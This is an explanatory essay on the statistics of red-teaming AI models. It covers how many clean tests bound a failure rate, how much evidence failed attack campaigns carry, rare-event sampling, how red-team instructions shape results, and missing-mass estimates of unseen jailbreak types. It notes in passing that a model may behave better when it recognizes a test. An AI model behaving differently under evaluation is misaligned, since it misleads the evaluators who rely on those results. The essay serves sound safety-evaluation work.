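Successes can also be useful even when they are rare. OpenAI says that the UK AI Security Institute's tests of its safeguards, manual and automated, produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded by changing its products, policy enforcement and classifier training. A dozen successes would barely show in a plot of attack success rates, but each repair may block many related prompts.

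Returns therefore diminish for a fixed attack on a fixed list, and probably for a team that keeps using the same methods. The results from GPT-Red and the automated attack on Anthropic's filters show that a new method can find many more failures after an old one has slowed down. A curve fitted to the old method's results can't predict when that will happen.

### Does dimension explain the curves?

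The formulas for repeated attempts depend on how p varies between requests, and none of them contains the dimension of the failing region.

A simple model shows how large differences in p can arise without any difference in dimension. Suppose a model refuses everything on one side of a flat boundary in the space of its input embeddings, and the attacker adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number. If the request lies a distance m from the boundary, an attempt crosses it with probability

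1 − Φ(m/σ).

As with randomized smoothing, only the noise at right angles to the boundary matters, so the result is the same for 100 numbers as for 70,000. At m = 2σ, each attempt has a 2.3% chance of succeeding, and an attacker needs about 44 attempts on average. At m = 4σ, the chance falls to 0.003% and the average rises to more than 31,000 attempts, so most tests would record the request as safe.

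Biroli's model likewise assumes a single flat boundary inside the network between safe and unsafe text. It reproduces the measured curves using the heights of the barriers each request must cross, and does not estimate how many dimensions lie on the unsafe side.

Dimension could still have an indirect effect, because a region that is wide in many directions tends to lie closer to a given input, which would reduce m and raise p. Nobody appears to have tested this, which would require measuring the region's dimension, its distance from each request and the success rate of repeated attempts on the same model.

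## What does a test that finds nothing show?

If no attack in a test succeeds, the tester can put an upper limit on how often the model fails on prompts like the ones tested. About 300 prompts are enough to detect failures that happen once in 100 prompts, but detecting failures that happen once in 100,000 takes about 300,000. The limit doesn't depend on the dimension of the failing region. It applies only to prompts like the ones tested, and attackers can choose different ones.

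### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on a share p of prompts, and a tester draws n of them independently. The chance that the model fails on none of them is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

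p ≈ 3/n.

If a test of n independent, randomly chosen inputs finds no failures, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the true failure rate is at most 3/n. This means that if the rate were above 3/n, at least 95% of such tests would find a failure. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 3/n, because that probability also depends on what the tester knew beforehand.

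*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to public sets of test prompts. AdvBench, a widely used set, contains 520 harmful requests. If a model refuses them all, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate on requests of this kind is below 1 − 0.05^(1/520), which is 0.57%, or about one failure in 174 requests.

The same formula gives the chance that a test misses every failure:

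| True failure rate | 520 prompts find nothing | 2,100 prompts find nothing | 100,000 prompts find nothing | Prompts needed to bring this chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 299 |
| 0.001 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.0001 | 94.9% | 81.1% | under 0.1% | 29,956 |
| 0.00001 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 36.8% | 299,572 |

The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, so none of them can reliably detect a failure rate of 0.001. A model with a failure rate of 0.00001 would almost certainly pass AdvBench, but if users sent it a million such requests a day, it would fail about ten times a day.

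Dimension appears nowhere in these formulas, because the tester is estimating a failure rate, not listing every failing input.

### How much a clean result should change the odds

Kaur measures the evidence in a clean result by comparing two hypotheses. Under one, the model has an elevated failure rate p. Under the other, it has an acceptable rate rp, where r is a fraction such as one half. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean result under the first hypothesis divided by the chance under the second:

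Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^n.

Multiplying the earlier odds of an elevated rate by Λ gives the new odds. Suppose a developer initially thinks the two hypotheses are equally likely, and the model then passes all 520 prompts. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, Λ is 0.073, and the probability of the elevated rate falls from 50% to 7%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ is 0.77, and the probability falls only to 44%.

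How small Λ needs to be depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds start out even, the developer should wait until Λ is at most 0.01. With r at one half, reaching that threshold takes 915 clean prompts if the elevated rate is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

A tester can afford only some maximum number N of independent trials, which limits how far a clean result can shift the odds. Kaur calls this limit the evidential ceiling. If τ is the required value of Λ, a clean result can reach it only for elevated rates above roughly

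p_min = ln(1/τ) / (N(1 − r)).

With 100,000 trials and r at one half, a clean result can't halve the odds if the elevated rate is below about one in 72,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular catastrophic failure is that rare, because the true rates are mostly unknown. The 100,000 trials are also an assumption, and an automated attacker might run many more. But running ten times as many would reduce p_min only by a factor of ten.

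Kaur also finds that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. With 520 prompts, an elevated failure rate of 1% and an acceptable rate of 0.5%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure. Both results favour the acceptable rate, because testers would expect about five failures at the elevated rate and about three at the acceptable one. If the acceptable rate stays at half the elevated rate, a single failure counts against the model only when the elevated rate is below about 0.27%, and it outweighs a clean result only below about 0.13%. Whatever the rates, a failure that testers can reproduce proves that the model can fail in that way, while no clean result can prove that it can't.

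### When one campaign is one trial

Red teams usually adjust their attacks to the model's replies instead of drawing prompts at random. To cover this case, Kaur replaces the two failure rates with the probabilities that a whole campaign succeeds, q₁ against an unsafe model and q₀ against an acceptable one. After n failed campaigns,

Λ = [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]^n.

Suppose a campaign succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe models and 10% of the time against acceptable ones. One failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If random prompts succeed 0.1% of the time against unsafe models and 0.05% of the time against acceptable ones, the same shift takes about 4,400 failed prompts with no successes. If the campaign instead succeeds 85% of the time against acceptable models, a failure divides the odds by only 1.5. If it succeeds equally often against both, a failure is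 no evidence. An attacker with a high success rate against unsafe models is therefore a good tester only if its rate against acceptable models is much lower.

In this formula, n is the number of campaigns. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different tester or without any knowledge from the first. Kaur thinks the most likely way to misuse the formula in the evaluator's favour is to count each prompt as a trial.

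To measure q₁, testers need a reference model that they know is unsafe. Suppose, for example, that this model is GPT-5.1. In OpenAI's prompt-injection results for GPT-5.1, GPT-Red had a success rate of 84% and human testers had one of 13%. If an acceptable model would fail in 1% of scenarios, one failed attempt by GPT-Red divides the odds that the tested model is unsafe by about six, while one failed attempt by the human testers divides them by only 1.14.

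The 1% in this example is invented, and Kaur's campaign rates are illustrative too. Measuring q₀ is hard because it requires a model already known to be acceptable. A model might also behave better when it recognizes a test, and then the rate measured on the reference model would make a clean result look stronger than it is.

### Can a cleverer search beat the limit?

In Kaur's analysis, the number of trials needed grows in proportion to 1/p. Kaur says the boundary would move if an adaptive method were found whose number of trials grows more slowly than 1/p when failures are rare. Several papers from 2026 describe methods that might do this.

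Searching in stages can reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of a rare event. According to *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), estimating a probability of one in 100,000 may take about a million ordinary samples. The paper's method generates more continuations of the partial replies that seem most likely to end in the rare event. In an idealized case, the event occurs when a reply passes five stages, and 10% of replies pass each one. Sampling 1,000 continuations at each stage and multiplying the five estimates gives the overall probability with a typical error of about 20%, from 5,000 samples. A million ordinary samples would contain about ten occurrences and give a typical error of about 30%.

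Another approach is importance sampling, which *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies to harmful replies to a given prompt. The tester samples replies from a second model that gives harmful ones more often, then weights each reply by its probability under the tested model divided by its probability under the second model. If a harmful reply is 10,000 times as likely under the second model, it counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure.

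Both methods need a good guide to where the failures are. If the guide is wrong, the search can find nothing even though failures exist. Importance sampling for a single prompt also does not show which prompts people will send.

Knowing a task's steps reduces the number of tests needed the most. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests that start an AI agent at each step of a dangerous task. Suppose the task has four steps in a fixed order, and any failure sends the agent back to the start. If the agent fails all eight tests at each step, 32 in total, the paper's formula puts its chance of completing the task in one uninterrupted run below one in 10,000, with 95% confidence. Reaching the same bound by testing the whole task from start to finish would take 29,956 runs, all of them failures. Testing by step takes far fewer because a one-in-10,000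 chance over four equally hard steps means a 10% chance at each, and an agent with that chance would rarely fail all 32 tests.

The result depends heavily on whether every failure sends the agent back to the start. If it does, ten clean tests at each of four steps certify a risk of at most 1%, with 97.5% confidence, for up to 169 attempted steps. If the agent instead keeps its progress, the same tests certify that risk for only ten attempted steps. The guarantee also requires that the agent never does better at a step in real use than in the prepared test, which the tests can't check.

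These methods can find a failure in fewer than 1/p tests because the tester knows something about how failures happen. Kaur's limit still applies to a jailbreak with no known stages and no good way to guide the search.

### Near-copies and unfamiliar prompts

Test writers often produce many prompts from a few templates, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the next. The usual correction treats n prompts as equivalent to

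n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Here m is the number of prompts per template, and ρ is the correlation between results for prompts from the same template. Suppose 520 prompts come from 20 templates, 26 from each, and ρ is 0.1. They are worth about 149 independent prompts, so the limit on the failure rate rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%. Writing more prompts from the same 20 templates barely helps. Even an unlimited number would be worth only 200 independent prompts.

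Published results often leave out the information needed for this correction. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five replies to each of 328 prompts and found that four prompts produced at least one harmful reply. That puts the share of such prompts between 0.33% and 3.09%, with 95% confidence. But the risk to users depends on the share of replies that are harmful, and the report didn't state how many of the 1,640 replies were.

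A larger sample also can't correct for testing the wrong prompts. If 2% of attackers write in a language that the test leaves out, and the model always fails in that language, the failure rate is at least 2% even if a million tests find no failures.

Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. On two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 and 0.19 against one another, but only 0.057 and 0.055 against the real queries. The benchmarks therefore don't represent ordinary use, but they could still resemble real attacks, since a good set of attacks should look unlike ordinary conversation. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic that could settle the question. The jailbreaks that *WildTeaming at Scale* drew from public chat logs might be a place to start.

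### Instructions shape what testers find

The instructions for a red-teaming exercise also influence its results. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found that instructions ranged from a general request to make the model misbehave to detailed lists of harms.

They then ran an experiment with an AI model as the attacker. They produced 45 versions of the instructions for five real exercises, naming different harms in more or less detail. The attacker used each version to make 100 attacks on each of five models. On average, 18.3% of attacks succeeded when the instructions named a broad area of harm, 16.1% when they named a narrower one, and 17.3% when they also specified a particular harm.

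Some differences were much larger. When the topic was physical harm, the same attacker succeeded against one model, GLM-5.2, 13.9% of the time with the broad instructions and 5.3% with the most specific ones. If ten such attacks were independent, the chance that all ten would fail would be 22% with the broad instructions and 58% with the most specific ones.

Across the whole experiment, changing the harm typically shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of 1.24, nearly as much as changing the model (1.31). Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they defined the harm. But with only five original sets of instructions, other differences between them could explain both results. The experiment also had no human attackers, who may respond differently to the same instructions.

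Feffer and colleagues conclude that a red-teaming exercise can't rule out harms that its instructions never mentioned. A developer who reports finding no harms should therefore publish the instructions, or at least describe them.

### Kinds of failure nobody has seen yet

Testers who have already found many failures can use them to estimate how much they have missed. Suppose a red team has collected 1,000 successful attacks and sorted them by type, and 60 types appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next successful attack is of a new type is

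60 / 1,000 = 6%.

The chance that the next attack is of a new type is called the missing mass. The statistician I. J. Good published this estimate of it in 1953 and credited the estimate to Alan Turing. If we put the 1,000 attacks in random order, the last one has a 6% chance of being a new type, because 60 of the 1,000 share their type with no other attack. If the attacks are independent draws from the same source, the next attack should also be new about 6% of the time.

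The estimate can be quite inaccurate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee that, with a probability of at least 1 − γ, the error after N independent draws is at most

1/N + 2.42 · √(ln(4/γ)/N).

For N = 1,000 and 95% confidence, the error bound is 16 percentage points, so the true value could be from 0 to 22%. Guaranteeing an error of at most one point would take about 260,000 findings. The bound has to hold for every distribution of types, so the typical error may be much smaller.

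The 6% applies to successful attacks. If the team needed 100,000 attempts to get its 1,000 successes, the chance that the next attempt finds a new type is 0.06%. The estimate also doesn't show whether the missing mass contains a hundred types or a million, or how dangerous they are. If a test finds no failures, there are no types to count, so the tester has to use the rule of three or count something other than failures.

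### What software testers have learned

Software testers often count the paths that inputs take through a program's code. A fuzzer is a program that feeds other software enormous numbers of semi-random inputs to make it crash. In *STADS* (2018), Marcel Böhme treats each path as a species and each input as an animal that an ecologist has caught. The chance of finding a new path is then an upper limit on the chance of finding a new crash.

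In one example, a fuzzer sent 63.6 million inputs to an image-processing library in 12 hours without a crash. Exactly 447 paths through the code had been taken only once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was 447/63.6 million, or about one in 142,000. After another 12 hours, the estimate was about one in 1.3 million.

If the inputs were independent, the rule of three would put the crash rate after the first 12 hours at no more than about one in 21 million, a much lower figure. But this fuzzer saves inputs that reach new paths and mutates them further. The mutated inputs can reach code that earlier inputs had almost no chance of reaching, so the crash rate can rise during the test.

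Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, used data from almost 300 programs to study how much extra computing power helps find bugs. Finding the same bugs twice as fast took twice as many machines, but the number needed grew exponentially with each additional bug. This pattern would arise if the bugs' probabilities were spread evenly over many orders of magnitude, because each doubling of inputs would then bring roughly the same number of new bugs within reach. They simulated the additional machines by speeding up the clock on recorded tests, which ignores the overhead of coordinating real machines. Like the curves for repeated jailbreak attempts, their law also assumes a fixed search method.

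The Good-Turing estimate can also be far too high. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) describes an imaginary program in which one run enters a rarely used branch and passes through about a thousand new pieces of code. After 100 runs, 1,021 pieces have appeared exactly once, so the estimate is 10.2, which is impossible for a probability. Counting the runs that contain at least one such piece instead gives 3 out of 100. Jailbreaks need the same correction, because the prompts in *WildTeaming at Scale* used about six tactics each.

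A fuzzer's inputs are poor evidence of how people use the software. In *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) therefore apply the estimate to reports from users. They propose s/n as an upper bound on the chance that a user encounters an unreported defect, where n is the number of reports, each recording one user's encounter with a defect, and s is the number of defects that appear in exactly one report.

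The bound holds only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, s/n averaged 29.3% and the true chance averaged 27.7%, but s/n was at least as high as the true chance in only 53% of runs. A developer who relied on a single estimate would have underestimated the risk almost half the time.

The method also needs a record of every encounter with a defect. Public bug lists usually contain each defect once, however many users it affects, so nearly every defect would look rare. A programme that rewards only the first person to report a jailbreak would have the same problem. The bound applies only to the software as tested, and fixing a common defect can expose others that it had hidden.

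A tester who recalculates an ordinary Good-Turing bound after every test, and stops as soon as it looks low enough, will sometimes stop because of a lucky streak. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound that holds throughout testing with a chosen probability, such as 95%. On records of real coding agents, it was also tighter than the ordinary bound. Developers can decide what counts as a new failure, for example any failure that their existing fixes wouldn't prevent. The test cases must be independent draws from the tasks that users will bring, or differ from them in a known way.

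### When the attacker adapts

The shuffling argument behind the Good-Turing estimate works only if any finding could equally well have come last. An attacker who learns from each attempt breaks this assumption, because later attacks depend on earlier ones and can succeed in ways that the first attacks couldn't.

Böhme's 2018 experiments with adaptive fuzzers suggested that the resulting errors in the estimates shrink as the test continues. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the standard estimates were substantially too low for such fuzzers, because the chance of finding a given bug rises as the fuzzer learns. An engineer who stopped when the estimated risk reached an acceptable level might have needed to test for orders of magnitude longer before the actual risk reached it. The three researchers developed new estimators to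 correct for this, but an estimator designed for a fuzzer with known rules may not work for a person who can invent a new kind of attack.

After release, attackers can also avoid everything the testers found. Suppose the missing mass is 6% and the developer has fixed every known type of jailbreak. Users who pick jailbreaks the way the testers did would use an unfixed type about 6% of the time. An attacker who knows which types no longer work will try only other types, so every successful attack could be of a type the testers never saw.
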